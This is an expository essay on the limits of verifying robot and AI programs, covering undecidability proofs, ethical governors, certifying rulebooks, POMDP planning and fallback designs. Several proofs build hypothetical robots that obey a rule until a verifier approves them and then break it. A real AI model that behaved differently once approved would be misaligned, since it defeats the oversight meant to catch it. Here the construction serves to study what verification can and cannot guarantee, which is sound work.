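Every cycle is short because it contains at most one step of the simulation. If T never halts, the robot stands still forever and obeys the rule. If T halts after a million steps, the robot stands still for a million cycles and then becomes the speeder, which breaks the rule in at least one possible run. By the first condition, this still counts as a violation despite the earlier idling. The robot therefore obeys the speed rule exactly when T never halts, so an algorithm that could always determine whether such a robot obeys the rule would solve the halting problem.

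Some rules forbid idling. Suppose orders keep arriving and the robot must never stop making deliveries. The robot now delivers parcels as the rule requires while it simulates T in the background, and if T halts, it stands still forever. By the second condition, the deliveries it has already made do not count as obeying the rule. The robot therefore again complies exactly when T never halts.

These two cases cover every rule that is regular and non-trivial, since an idle robot either satisfies a rule or breaks it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also point out that the robots that satisfy such a rule do not form a confirmable set. Even an inspector who has unlimited time and never has to reject a robot cannot approve every robot that satisfies the rule without also approving one that breaks it.

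The 2021 proof used the same idea without idle robots. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann started from a well-behaved program and added a simulation of a machine, which advanced a hundred steps per cycle. If the simulated machine stopped, the program switched to worse actions.

### Verifiers that test the robot

Inspectors can test a robot as well as read its program, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's second theorem concerns verifiers that do both. Such a verifier has the robot's complete program, chooses the situations the robot meets, watches for a finite time and then answers yes or no. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen don't assume that the verifier is an algorithm, only that it is consistent, meaning that if it rejects a robot after one test, it would also have rejected that robot after any other. They prove that, for every regular, non-trivial rule, no such verifier is right about every robot.

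The proof uses a robot that can observe the verifier's progress, including the verdict. The robot obeys the rule unless a verifier approves the robot, after which it breaks the rule, so a "yes" is wrong. If the verdict is "no", the consistency assumption implies that no other test would have led to approval either. The robot therefore never breaks the rule, and the "no" is also wrong.

This argument does not involve the halting problem, so it also applies to robots with modest computers. It requires the robot to learn the verdict. An inspector could try to conceal the verdict, but a robot that finds itself at work on the street could infer that it has passed. Wrongly refusing a robot is also much less harmful than wrongly approving one. An inspector who reads the program and finds a branch that starts speeding after approval can refuse the robot. Under the theorem this refusal is a mistake,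 because the refused robot never speeds, but it injures nobody. The theorem rules out only a verifier that is both sound and complete, so a sound one is still possible.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann had proved a similar result for robots with limited memory that send each other instructions. Suppose one robot faces a trolley problem in which going left is acceptable and going right is not, and another robot is about to tell it which way to go. A module is supposed to predict whether the instruction will be acceptable. The sender's program uses that module to predict whether a robot with the receiver's program would send an acceptable instruction in its place, and then sends the opposite kind. When both robots run this program, the module is predicting the sender's own instruction, so the prediction is wrong.

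The module must be small enough for the robot to run, or the robot must be connected to it. An inspector can therefore block this particular trick by using a larger computer that is not connected to the robot.

Both papers conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components meant to keep a robot from acting unethically. But the proofs rule out only a governor that correctly judges the conduct of every robot. A governor that blocks individual actions, like the circuit that cuts a speeding robot's power, does not have to judge every robot correctly.

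### Where the computing power comes from

The delivery robot has to store the tape of the machine it simulates, and the tape may grow without limit. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore assume that each robot either has the power of a Turing machine on board or can hand the simulation to a computer in the cloud, which reports back if T stops. No robot or data centre has unlimited memory, and they admit that the assumption is too strong in practice, even for robots with many terabytes. They say the theorem shows the limits an inspector may approach.

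Removing a robot's memory does not always make its program easy to check, because the surroundings can serve as memory. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that remember none of their past actions, cannot send messages and have no common sense of direction. The robots stand on a ring of discrete places. Each one looks at where the others are, computes a move from a simple arithmetical formula, and moves one place or stays put. They asked whether two robots can end up on the same place, given a ring of some size and some starting arrangement without collisions.

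If the robots act at their own pace, this question is undecidable. The proof uses 42 robots to simulate a simple machine with two counters, whose halting problem is undecidable. The gaps between the robots store the counters' values, and the robots carry out the machine's instructions by moving. One robot looks at the ring at the start and decides to move, but delays the move. A second robot moves only when the arrangement shows that the machine has halted. The first robot then completes its outdated move and hits the second. On a large enough ring, a collision is possible exactly when the machine halts.

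However, Sangnier and colleagues show that the question is decidable if the robots all look and move together. The robots may start in any arrangement without a collision, including the last one before a crash. A checker therefore only has to determine whether a single step can lead from a collision-free arrangement to a collision, and an existing kind of automatic solver can handle the resulting formula for all ring sizes at once. The same method works for robots that act at their own pace if the rules never call for more than one robot to move at a time, which the checker can also determine.

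A ring of any given size has only finitely many arrangements, so the problem becomes undecidable only when the guarantee has to cover rings of every size. Robot makers face a similar problem if they want one guarantee for every building in which a robot may work. Aminof, Murano and colleagues (2022) give this as a motivation for *Verification of agent navigation in partially-known environments*, mentioning physical agents designed for many environments rather than one. In an earlier paper, *Verification of asynchronous mobile-robots in partially-known environments*, Rubin, Zuleger and colleagues (2015) found that an algorithm can check such robots on unknown maps if the robots take a bounded number of turns. Without the bound, the problem is undecidable even for robots that sense only what is near them.

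### Every program in the family

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem about reading programs concerns a verifier that must judge every program in a family, and the family must include the robot that simulates T. They assume a programmer can combine any robot in the family with an idle one that runs a background computation. If a manufacturer forbids such combinations, its family is smaller and the proof no longer applies to it.

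Research on Golog, a logic-based language for programming robots and other agents, shows how such restrictions can help. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains that verifying Golog programs is undecidable in general, so an early automatic system did not always finish. Researchers then looked for classes of programs for which an algorithm always gives an answer. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) lists several, including programs whose description of the world never includes more than a fixed number of objects at once. A delivery program might qualify if it never keeps track of more than 200 parcels, doors and people at once.

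Another class forbids circular dependencies between changeable facts. For example, if an action's effect on the robot's location depends on whether a door is open, then no action's effect on the door can depend on the robot's location. This would exclude some natural programs, since robots open doors by going up to them. Engineers can check whether a program meets this restriction before they start verifying it.

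In 2021 van Leeuwen and Wiedermann recommended limiting the programs that robots may run, or else removing the need to know such properties. In 2022 Wiedermann and van Leeuwen reached much the same practical conclusion and called for "correctness-by-construction", which means developing a system so that it meets its requirements from the outset. Neither theorem implies that a robot built this way will fail.

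### Delivering the parcel at least once

Regularity excludes one of the most natural rules for a delivery robot, that it deliver the parcel at least once. This rule meets the first condition, because adding idling to the front of a stream without a delivery does not add a delivery. It does not meet the second, because a stream of pure idling breaks the rule, but a stream in which the robot delivers the parcel and then idles forever satisfies it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem therefore does not apply to this rule.

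The question is still undecidable. A robot can be programmed to stand still while it simulates T and to deliver the parcel if T halts. If the parcel and the customer can wait, the robot delivers the parcel if and only if T halts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses this construction to prove a general result without assuming regularity. If a rule judges programs only by their visible actions, and some programs obey it while others break it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys the rule.

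In Pérez-Acle's model, the observer sees which actions occur and in what order, but has no clock. The missing clock matters because a deadline can make the question decidable. Suppose the robot must deliver the parcel within its first thousand cycles. Its sensors can produce only finitely many sequences of a thousand readings, so if every sequence is possible, a checker can try them all. This rule is non-trivial and decidable, so Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem would be false without its regularity condition.

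They also write that being legal and being ethical are easily seen to be regular. This is plausible for prohibitions but doubtful for duties that a robot can fulfil once and for all. If the law requires a robot to register with the city but sets no deadline, an idle robot breaks the law, whereas a robot that registers and then idles does not. A law with such a duty does not meet the second condition, but Pérez-Acle's construction still shows that compliance with it is undecidable.

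### What a finite record can settle

Whether a robot "delivers at least once" is undecidable, but a checker that can simulate the robot and its surroundings can confirm it when it is true. The checker runs the simulation until the parcel arrives and then approves the robot.

Pérez-Acle works out which requirements allow this. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every entry must come with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time, although finding it may take forever. Such a rulebook can cover every program in a category and no others if and only if membership in the category is confirmable.

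Applied to a delivery robot in a simulated environment, the results for Pérez-Acle's three requirements, together with the delivery rule, are as follows:

| Requirement | Can a breach always be confirmed? | Can compliance always be confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive onto the motorway | Yes | No |
| Keep a secret out of the public log | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
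| Deliver the parcel at least once | No | Yes |

The motorway rule is the familiar case of a controller that must never send a forbidden command.

Secrecy is harder to check. Suppose the robot can detect whether a customer's burglar alarm is on, and publishes a log of its work. To keep the alarm's state secret, the log must contain the same entries in the same order whether the alarm is on or off, although the timing may differ. A program that publishes the secret if T halts keeps it exactly when T never halts, so compliance is not confirmable. For breaches, Pérez-Acle uses a program that publishes one entry immediately if the alarm is off, but only after T halts if the alarm is on. This program reveals the secret exactly when T never halts, so breaches are not confirmable either. An observer who sees the entry in one log but not in another cannot tell whether it will appear later or never.

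Proving that a program answers every request can require proving that T never halts, and so can proving that a program leaves some request unanswered. In the first case, the program answers request number n unless T halts within n steps, and otherwise never answers it. This program answers every request exactly when T never halts. In the second case, the program waits for T to halt before it answers any request, so it leaves requests unanswered exactly when T never halts.

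In general, a category of programs, judged by their visible behaviour, is confirmable exactly when a computer can generate a list of finite records such that a program belongs to the category if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. "Delivers at least once" passes this test because nothing the robot does after a delivery can undo it. A category can fail this test in two ways. A program that has complied so far may break the rule with a later action, as in the motorway case. Or compliance may require infinitely many actions, which no finite record can contain, as in the case of the requests.

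The category containing a program that never does anything visible is therefore never confirmable, unless it contains all programs. Such a program obeys every pure prohibition, so nobody can confirm compliance with such a prohibition for every compliant program. The second condition of regularity excludes rules that a robot can satisfy with a finite amount of activity, which explains why Wiedermann and van Leeuwen found that compliance with the remaining rules was never confirmable.

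Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules in a confirmable form where possible, for example by requiring a program to publish a signed statement before it acts. A rule could likewise require a delivery robot to test its brakes before its first trip. Such rules are useful, but they do not replace the prohibitions, because a robot that has tested its brakes can still run somebody over.

However many rules are added, no sound rulebook can certify every safe program. For any such rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it omits. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Because the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the action. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. This program does nothing useful, and the proof does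 not establish whether a sound rulebook must also omit programs that people need. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, random programs seldom caused difficulty. A time limit on the programs makes all these questions decidable, though answering them sometimes requires about as much computation as running a program for the whole limit.

### Lists that a checker can use

A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, O, from all those that the rule permits, P. The gatekeeper does its job if the set A of programs it admits lies between the two:

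```
O ⊆ A ⊆ P
```

The gatekeeper must admit every program in O and no program outside P. It may admit or exclude programs that are in P but not in O. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set contains O and is contained in P. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs without a verdict forever, a confirmable set between O and P is enough.

Whether such a set exists depends on which programs the gatekeeper must admit. If O contains every safe program, then A must equal P, and the earlier impossibility result applies. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that uses randomness and must never admit a forbidden program can do no more than a deterministic one that is allowed to wait.

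The task can be easy if O is a modest set. Pérez-Acle's simplest example is a set of obviously harmless two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise them from their text. A more useful list for a delivery robot might contain programs that choose a route from an approved table and a speed from a fixed set of values, none above walking pace. If the robot's other software carries out these choices correctly, every program on the list obeys the speed rule. The program that simulates T is not on the list, so the checker never has to find out whether T halts.

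Some computer systems already work this way. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core, but a verifier admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that the recipient can check, as the engineer's software could have done at the railway switch.

A short list of permitted programs limits the work a robot can do. If roadworks close the only approved route to a customer, the delivery robot may have no permitted program that gets the parcel there. It will then obey the speed rule but fail to deliver. A longer list, or a robot that plans its own routes, could avoid some of these failures, but then the robot has to find a plan that works.

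## Proofs about the tasks a robot has to solve

Whether a robot can do its job is a separate question from whether anyone can check it. A delivery robot bolted to the floor is easy to check but can't deliver anything. A robot may also deliver every parcel even though its program is unreadable. Undecidability also affects whether a robot can do its job, because some planning problems are undecidable even when the robot has a complete and correct description of its world.

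### Planning without seeing everything

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. When it tries to move to the next room, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. It cannot tell whether there is mail unless it is in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss the mail. The robot therefore has to act on probabilities.

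The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a finite set of sensor readings. A table T gives the probability T(o, q | p, a) that action a, taken in state p, leads to state q and produces reading o. The robot knows the table but not the current state. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it after every action and reading:

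```
new b(q) = ( sum over p of b(p) · T(o, q | p, a) ) / P(o)
```

P(o) is the total probability of the reading, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a delivery robot stands before two doors. The customer is behind one of them, and opening the other sets off an alarm and ends the delivery. The robot can scan the doors as often as it likes, and each scan points to the correct door 85% of the time. The robot initially gives each door a 50% chance of being correct. One scan pointing left raises the left door's probability to 85%, a second to 97.0% and a third to 99.5%. A scan pointing right cancels one pointing left, so the probabilities depend only on how many more scans have pointed to one door than to the other. If that difference is k, the favoured door is correct with probability 0.85^k / (0.85^k + 0.15^k).

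There is no best plan here, because waiting for a larger lead always improves the odds. The "best chance" of success means the highest probability that plans can approach. Here it is 1, although no plan that ever opens a door reaches it.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every planning problem, whether some plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold, although a human can solve some of these problems by hand. Their longer paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), states that the result applies when the robot has no fixed time limit and has only probabilistic information about the state of the world.

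No algorithm can reliably approximate the robot's best chance of reaching its goal. As Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, no algorithm can even distinguish problems where this chance is above two thirds from those where it is below one third. If the robot could always see the exact state, an algorithm could calculate the chance efficiently.

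### A lock that tests a computation

The proof translates the halting problem into a planning problem for a robot with no sensors. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents the version that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989 using ideas from Rūsiņš Freivalds. The proof can be illustrated with a robot at a locked door that has a keypad but no display.

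Like the proof about robots on a ring, this one uses machines with two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step the machine tests which counters are zero, changes each by at most one, and enters a new state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that these machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Given any counter machine, the robot has to type a record of a run in which that machine halts. For each step, the robot presses 0 as many times as the first counter's value, 1 as many times as the second's, and then a key for the state. The lock's small, fixed memory is enough to check that the record has the right format, starts with both counters at zero, follows the machine's rules for changing state and ends in the halting state. But the lock cannot check that the counter values are consistent from one step to the next, because they may be too large to store.

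The lock checks them with coin flips instead. Suppose that a counter should stay the same, and the robot presses 0 i times in one step and j times in the next. The lock flips four fair coins:

- the red coin twice for each press in the first block
- the orange coin twice for each press in the second block
- the blue coin and the green coin once each for every press in either block

If i = j, the lock flips every coin 2i times, so red or orange is exactly as likely to come up heads every time as blue or green. If the blocks differ in length, the lock flips either red or orange fewer times than blue and green, so that coin is more likely to come up heads every time. With blocks of 10 and 22, red needs 20 heads in a row, while blue and green each need 32. Red's run is at least 2,048 times as likely as a run by blue or green. The lock also tracks the difference between the block lengths modulo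 12, which directly catches any difference smaller than 12.

An unbroken run by red or orange alone counts as evidence of a difference, and one by blue or green alone counts as evidence of equality. The lock makes this comparison for both counters at every step. It marks the whole record "correct" if every comparison gives evidence of equality, and "incorrect" if every comparison gives evidence of a difference. Nearly always, neither happens, so the lock gives no mark and the robot types the record again. A true record is equally likely to receive either mark, while a false one is more than 2,048 times as likely to be marked "incorrect" as "correct".

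The lock opens at the first "correct" and jams permanently at the tenth "incorrect". If the machine halts, the robot can open the door with probability above 99% by typing the true record repeatedly. If the machine never halts, every record contains an error, and no sequence of keys opens the door with probability above 1%. Anyone who could estimate the robot's best chance even roughly could therefore solve the halting problem.

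The robot's world in this proof is finite, whereas the delivery robot in the last section needed unlimited memory to simulate a Turing machine. In another version, Rote fixes a world with just 11 states and 53 actions and varies only the probabilities of the starting states, but it is still undecidable whether some plan succeeds with a probability above one quarter. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) note in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* that the problem remains undecidable even if the robot's controller must have finite memory. Any finite list of key presses fits in a finite memory, but nobody can set a limit in advance on how long the list must be.

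The lists can be extremely long. Rote estimates that a halting run of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions. A run of only ten steps would need about 8 × 10^60, so no robot will ever open such a door by this method, whether or not the machine halts.

### What the planner cannot find out

A planner with unlimited time can still find a good plan whenever there is one. Suppose a good plan must have a better than 90% chance of success. The robot can check every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on, calculating each plan's chance exactly. If any plan beats 90%, some plan of finite length does too, and the search will reach it. If there is no good plan, the robot cannot always find that out and may search forever.

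This weakens the argument that a robot will fail at a task because planning for it is undecidable. If the counter machine never halts, the robot fails to open the door, but so would a person or an all-knowing being, because the door almost never opens. If the machine halts, a working plan exists and the search eventually finds it. Because the problem is undecidable, the planner cannot always determine when to stop searching.

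Small changes to the question can make it decidable. The following table is for a finite world that the robot knows fully but sees only in part:

| What the robot wants to know | What an algorithm can do in every case |
|---|---|
| Best chance of reaching the goal, with no deadline | Not even a rough estimate |
| Best chance of reaching the goal within 1,000 steps | Calculate it exactly |
| Whether some plan reaches the goal with probability 1 | Decide it |
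| Best chance of never entering a forbidden state | Estimate it as closely as desired |

Planning also becomes decidable if we drop the probabilities and consider only which states are possible. A world with n states has at most 2^n sets of possible states, so the search is finite. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability* takes this approach for robots that must act indefinitely, either to keep some condition true or to reach a goal again and again. Without probabilities, however, a one-in-a-million event counts the same as a likely one.

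Fijalkow and colleagues found a class of problems in which an algorithm can estimate the best chance of success as closely as desired. In these problems, once the robot knows the state of the world, it never loses track of it. The two-door problem belongs to this class if the customer stays put. Their algorithm can take triply exponential time, so it is far from a practical planner. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) studied worlds in which the robot is certain to learn the exact state eventually, for example by passing a marker with a unique code. In such worlds, an algorithm can decide whether the robot can carry out a wide range of tasks with probability 1.

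### Moving among known obstacles

Much of a robot's planning is the geometrical problem of moving its body or arm from one position to another without hitting anything. If the robot knows where all the obstacles are and moves exactly as commanded, the problem is decidable however cluttered the room is. The shapes of the robot and the obstacles divide the infinitely many possible positions into finitely many regions, which an algorithm can search.

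The search may take a very long time. John Reif proved in 1979 that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, and John Canny later proved that it is in PSPACE (LaValle 2020, *Lower bounds for motion planning*). PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The hardest problems in this class appear to require exponential time. In Reif's proof, a robot with many dangling parts has to work its way through a system of tunnels, and the movements of the parts simulate a Turing machine with limited memory. The undecidability proofs use the same kind of simulation, but here the limit on memory makes the problem hard instead of undecidable.

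Motion planning can be PSPACE-hard even in simpler settings, such as rearranging rectangular objects in a rectangular room or playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. One form of planning under uncertainty in three dimensions is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Adding opponents can make motion planning undecidable. *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* analyses puzzles in which players move through a network of devices such as doors. The puzzles it covers are at worst PSPACE-complete with one player, but some games between two teams with no limit on the number of moves are undecidable.

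LaValle warns against reading too much into such theorems, including the encouraging ones. If we consider only robots whose position takes at most 2^1000 numbers to describe, which includes every robot anyone will build, then known algorithms solve motion planning in polynomial time. This is formally correct but has no practical value, because the constant is enormous.

In practice, engineers either restrict the problem or accept a weaker guarantee. Many planners sample random positions and connect those that the robot can move between. If there is a path with some room to spare, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the planner keeps sampling. If no path exists, the planner can sample forever without establishing that. These planners have the same limitation as the search for a plan at the locked door, even though the underlying problem is decidable, because their designers gave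 up a definite "no" to make them faster.

### Physical motion that simulates a computer

A robot may also have to predict how things around it will move. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that this can be undecidable even for one particle bouncing between a finite number of mirrors.

In Moore's design, the particle repeatedly passes through a flat surface, and its position there encodes the tape and state of a Turing machine. The digits of one coordinate give the symbols to the left of the machine's current square, and the digits of the other give the rest. Curved mirrors stretch one direction and compress the other, which shifts the digits to match the machine's movement along its tape. Each trip around the mirrors carries out one step of the machine. The machine halts if and only if the particle enters a certain region, so no algorithm can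 determine, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter that region.

Moore's system is unpredictable in the long run even for somebody who knows the starting position exactly, because there is no general shortcut to following the motion step by step. In a chaotic system, by contrast, predictions fail because small errors in measuring the starting position grow. Moore called his examples "somewhat contrived" but thought that three bodies moving under gravity might behave in a similarly complex way. Physicists have since found more undecidable systems, and David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the limits these systems impose are "inviolable".

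Robots are physical systems controlled by computers. A hybrid automaton models such a system with a finite number of modes and some quantities that change continuously in each mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank. With the valve in one position, the level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second, and in the other it rises by 1 to 3 cm per second. The safety question is whether the system can ever reach a bad state, such as an overflow.

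Henzinger and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always answer this question if rates of change stay within fixed ranges, as in the tank, and the system meets two other conditions. It must never compare quantities that change at different rates, and it must reset a quantity to a new value whenever that quantity's range of rates changes. If either condition is dropped, the question is undecidable in general. Even one stopwatch can make it undecidable. Suppose a delivery robot's controller has several ordinary clocks and a stopwatch that measures total driving time, pausing whenever the robot parks. No algorithm can determine, for every such controller, whether the robot can reach a bad state.

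A real water tank doesn't meet the second condition, because the water level does not jump to a new value when somebody turns the valve. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the tank, but that doesn't make the tank difficult to analyse.

### Noise and limited precision

Moore's particle has to encode the whole tape in its position. If the surface is a metre wide and each further symbol at least halves the region where the particle could be, then a symbol 50 squares from the machine's current square shifts the particle by less than 10^-15 metres, which is about the radius of a proton. Any vibration would erase a shift that small. Proofs about clocks have the same weakness. A typical proof stores the number n as a clock reading of 1/2^n seconds. By n = 30 the reading is below a nanosecond, so a robot whose clock ticks once per nanosecond cannot tell 30 from 31.

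The lock is different because randomness is part of its design. Its two possible outcomes, above 99% and below 1%, are also far enough apart that a small error in the final probability would not matter. But the lock needs coins that are exactly alike. Suppose red and orange come up heads 50.1% of the time, and blue and green 50%. For two equal blocks of 1,000 presses, the lock flips each coin 2,000 times, so red and orange are each about 54 times as likely as blue or green to come up heads every time. The lock would then usually reject true records. If an engineer knows a robot's success rates only to the nearest tenth of a percent, the problem is not specified precisely enough for this proof to apply.

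These constructions therefore fail as they stand when precision is limited. Some realistic tasks may still be undecidable, and the results on motion planning show that even decidable tasks can be hard.

### Deadlines and usable answers

One way to keep a robot from searching forever for a plan is to give its task a deadline. This leaves only finitely many plans to compare, though comparing them all may take far too long.

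Discounting is a softer version of a deadline, in which a reward loses a fixed fraction of its value with each step of delay. At 1% per step, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.004% of its original value. A planner can therefore ignore everything beyond some point, with a known limit on the resulting error. Madani and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether the discounted value exceeds an exact threshold, but an algorithm can approximate the value to any desired precision.

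Planners can also keep a usable answer available throughout the calculation. Fijalkow and colleagues describe heuristic search value iteration, a planning method that maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value of the best plan. With discounting, the gap between the bounds shrinks towards zero. The verification tools PRISM and Storm compute similar bounds on the chance of reaching a goal with no deadline. For these problems the gap is not guaranteed to close, but the bounds are correct whenever the calculation stops. If the bounds show after one second that a robot's plan works with a probability of at least 92% and that no plan can do better than 97%, there is little reason to keep calculating.

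### Guaranteeing safety without guaranteeing success

A robot that runs out of time without an acceptable plan can turn to a fallback. Suppose that it follows this procedure, beginning in a position where it can stop safely:

```
repeat:
    if the robot has found a next step after which,
            whatever happens, it can still stop safely:
        take that step
    else:
        stop safely and call a person
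```

The procedure allows a fixed time for finding each step. The robot can stop safely at the start, and every step it takes preserves that ability, so it can always stop safely. If stopping safely means committing no forbidden act from then on, the robot never commits one. The proof works even if nobody knows whether the robot can complete its task. For example, it can guarantee that a delivery robot will always be able to brake in time, even if nobody knows whether any open route leads to the customer.

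The guarantee covers only what the environment model includes, and it requires that the robot has a safe way to stop. Halting on a level crossing, for example, is not safe. Engineers have proved guarantees of this form for some real controllers, and robots in service rely on such fallbacks.

Planning theory has a matching asymmetry between avoiding harm and completing a task. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) proves that an algorithm can approximate the best chance of staying out of forbidden states for ever, even if the robot can only partly observe its world. The best chance of staying out of them for n steps is computable and falls towards the true value as n grows. The paper also gives lower bounds that rise towards the same value, so the algorithm can stop when the two bounds are close enough. For reaching a goal,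 the best chance within n steps rises towards the true value from below. But no algorithm can, in general, compute upper bounds that fall towards that value, since that would contradict the undecidability theorem.

A fallback makes the robot at the two doors less likely to open the wrong door, but also less likely to open the right one. Suppose it has time for five scans. If it must open a door, it does best to follow the majority, and it opens the wrong one 2.7% of the time. If it instead opens a door only when one side leads by three scans, and otherwise phones the customer, it opens the right door 84.9% of the time, opens the wrong one 0.5% of the time, and phones the remaining 14.6% of the time. If the alarm must never sound, the robot can never open a door, because no number of scans gives certainty.

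Such a robot often stops before finishing its task because its designers would rather it call for help than risk a mistake. They could make it finish more often by accepting more mistakes. A high rate of unfinished tasks may therefore reflect a cautious setting, and is not evidence that the robot has met an undecidable problem.

### Knowing when to ask for help

Wilson claims that any detector of a machine's own failures will itself sometimes fail. This is true of a detector that must catch every failure and never raise a false alarm. To ask for help at the locked door exactly when no plan has a good chance of opening it, a robot would have to solve the halting problem for counter machines.

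But a robot can ask for help more often than it needs to. The procedure above calls a person whenever the robot has not found an acceptable step in time, so it never has to determine whether one more minute of planning would have produced one. Some of these calls will be unnecessary, just as a sound verifier rejects some safe programs.

A more serious difficulty is a robot that is confident but wrong, for instance because it has misunderstood an instruction. Designers can address this statistically by measuring how often the robot is wrong when it is confident. Allen Ren and colleagues did this in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) with robots that used a language model to choose their next step.

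Suppose a customer tells the robot to leave a parcel with the neighbour, and there are two neighbours. The language model proposes several steps and gives each a score. The robot discards every step that scores below a threshold. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The designers set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose they want the robot to go wrong at most 10% of the time. They collect 99 test cases with known correct options, note the score the model gave the correct option in each, and set the threshold at the tenth lowest of these scores. In a new case of the same kind, the correct option's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. Otherwise the correct option remains, and either the robot carries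 it out or the person can choose it.

The method controls the error rate even when the language model is poor. A poor model gives low scores to correct options, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks more questions.

The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the test cases, that the correct option is among those proposed, that the person chooses correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The first assumption is the weakest in an open environment. If the designers collected their test cases in one city and the robot moves to another, the guarantee no longer holds until they collect new ones. The 10% is also an average over all cases. A robot could be right about nearly all ordinary deliveries and wrong about nearly all deliveries to hospitals, and still meet the target if hospitals are rare. An event that occurs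 once in 10,000 deliveries will probably not appear among 99 test cases.

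## What limits on time and memory change

The proofs that nobody can check every robot all rely on something unlimited. The railway proof needs inputs of any length, and the delivery robot that simulates a Turing machine needs unlimited memory. Real robots have neither. A real computer has finite memory, and halting is decidable for any computer with finite memory. The programming writer Mike James raised this objection in 2014 against Englert and colleagues' argument about autonomous weapons, and it is the most common objection to arguments from the halting problem.

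### Counting configurations

The objection is correct, because a machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself. Suppose we cut a Turing machine's tape to N squares. A configuration is a complete description of the machine at one moment: its state, the square it is scanning and the symbols on the tape. With X states and S symbols, the number of configurations is

```
X · N · S^N
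```

Predicting what the machine will do requires knowing its state, the contents of its tape and the square it is at. Even with the same state and tape, it can behave differently if it is at a different square.

If nothing from outside affects the machine, each configuration determines the next. A machine that is still running after X · N · S^N steps must have been in some configuration twice, so it will repeat the same loop forever. A checker can therefore find out whether the machine ever stops by running it for that many steps.

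For a machine with 10 states, 2 symbols and 300 squares of tape, which hold less than 38 bytes, the formula gives about 6 × 10^93 configurations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so there are about 60 trillion configurations for every atom. A computer that stepped through a billion configurations a second might need 10^67 times the age of the universe to finish.

The halting problem for such machines is decidable, but this way of deciding it is infeasible, meaning it takes more time or memory than anyone will ever have. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that answers every case correctly. The difference matters to engineers because they can often make an infeasible check feasible by making the system smaller or simpler, though it may not matter to someone who needs an answer before the robot leaves the depot.

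A check can be feasible despite a huge number of configurations if there is a shortcut. For example, a program that counts from 0 to the largest 300-bit number and then stops takes more than 10^90 steps, but anyone who reads it can see that it will stop. To prove that checking is slow, one has to show that no shortcut works for every program.

### Checking a program that has a deadline

Pérez-Acle proved a result of this kind for programs with a time limit. Such limits are common. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, limits the computation each transaction may use. A rule that a robot's program must not accelerate within its first T steps is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it accelerates. The same method works for the other requirements in Pérez-Acle's paper once they have a time limit. Checking that the program keeps a one-bit secret takes two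 runs, one for each value of the secret, and checking that it answers N requests takes N runs.

One might hope to get the answer faster by reading the code. Let `check(p, T)` be any checker that always finishes and is always right about whether program p obeys the rule for T steps. Pérez-Acle's proof turns it against a spoiler with a time limit:

```
define timed_spoiler():
    verdict = check(text of timed_spoiler, T)
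    if verdict is "permitted":
        accelerate      (forbidden)
    else:
        stop
```

Suppose the verdict arrives early enough for the spoiler to act on it within T steps. If the verdict is "permitted", the spoiler accelerates in time to break the rule. If it is "forbidden", the spoiler stops and never breaks the rule. The checker is wrong either way. But by assumption the checker is always right, so its verdict must arrive when the T steps are almost used up. The spoiler then has no time to accelerate, and "permitted" is correct.

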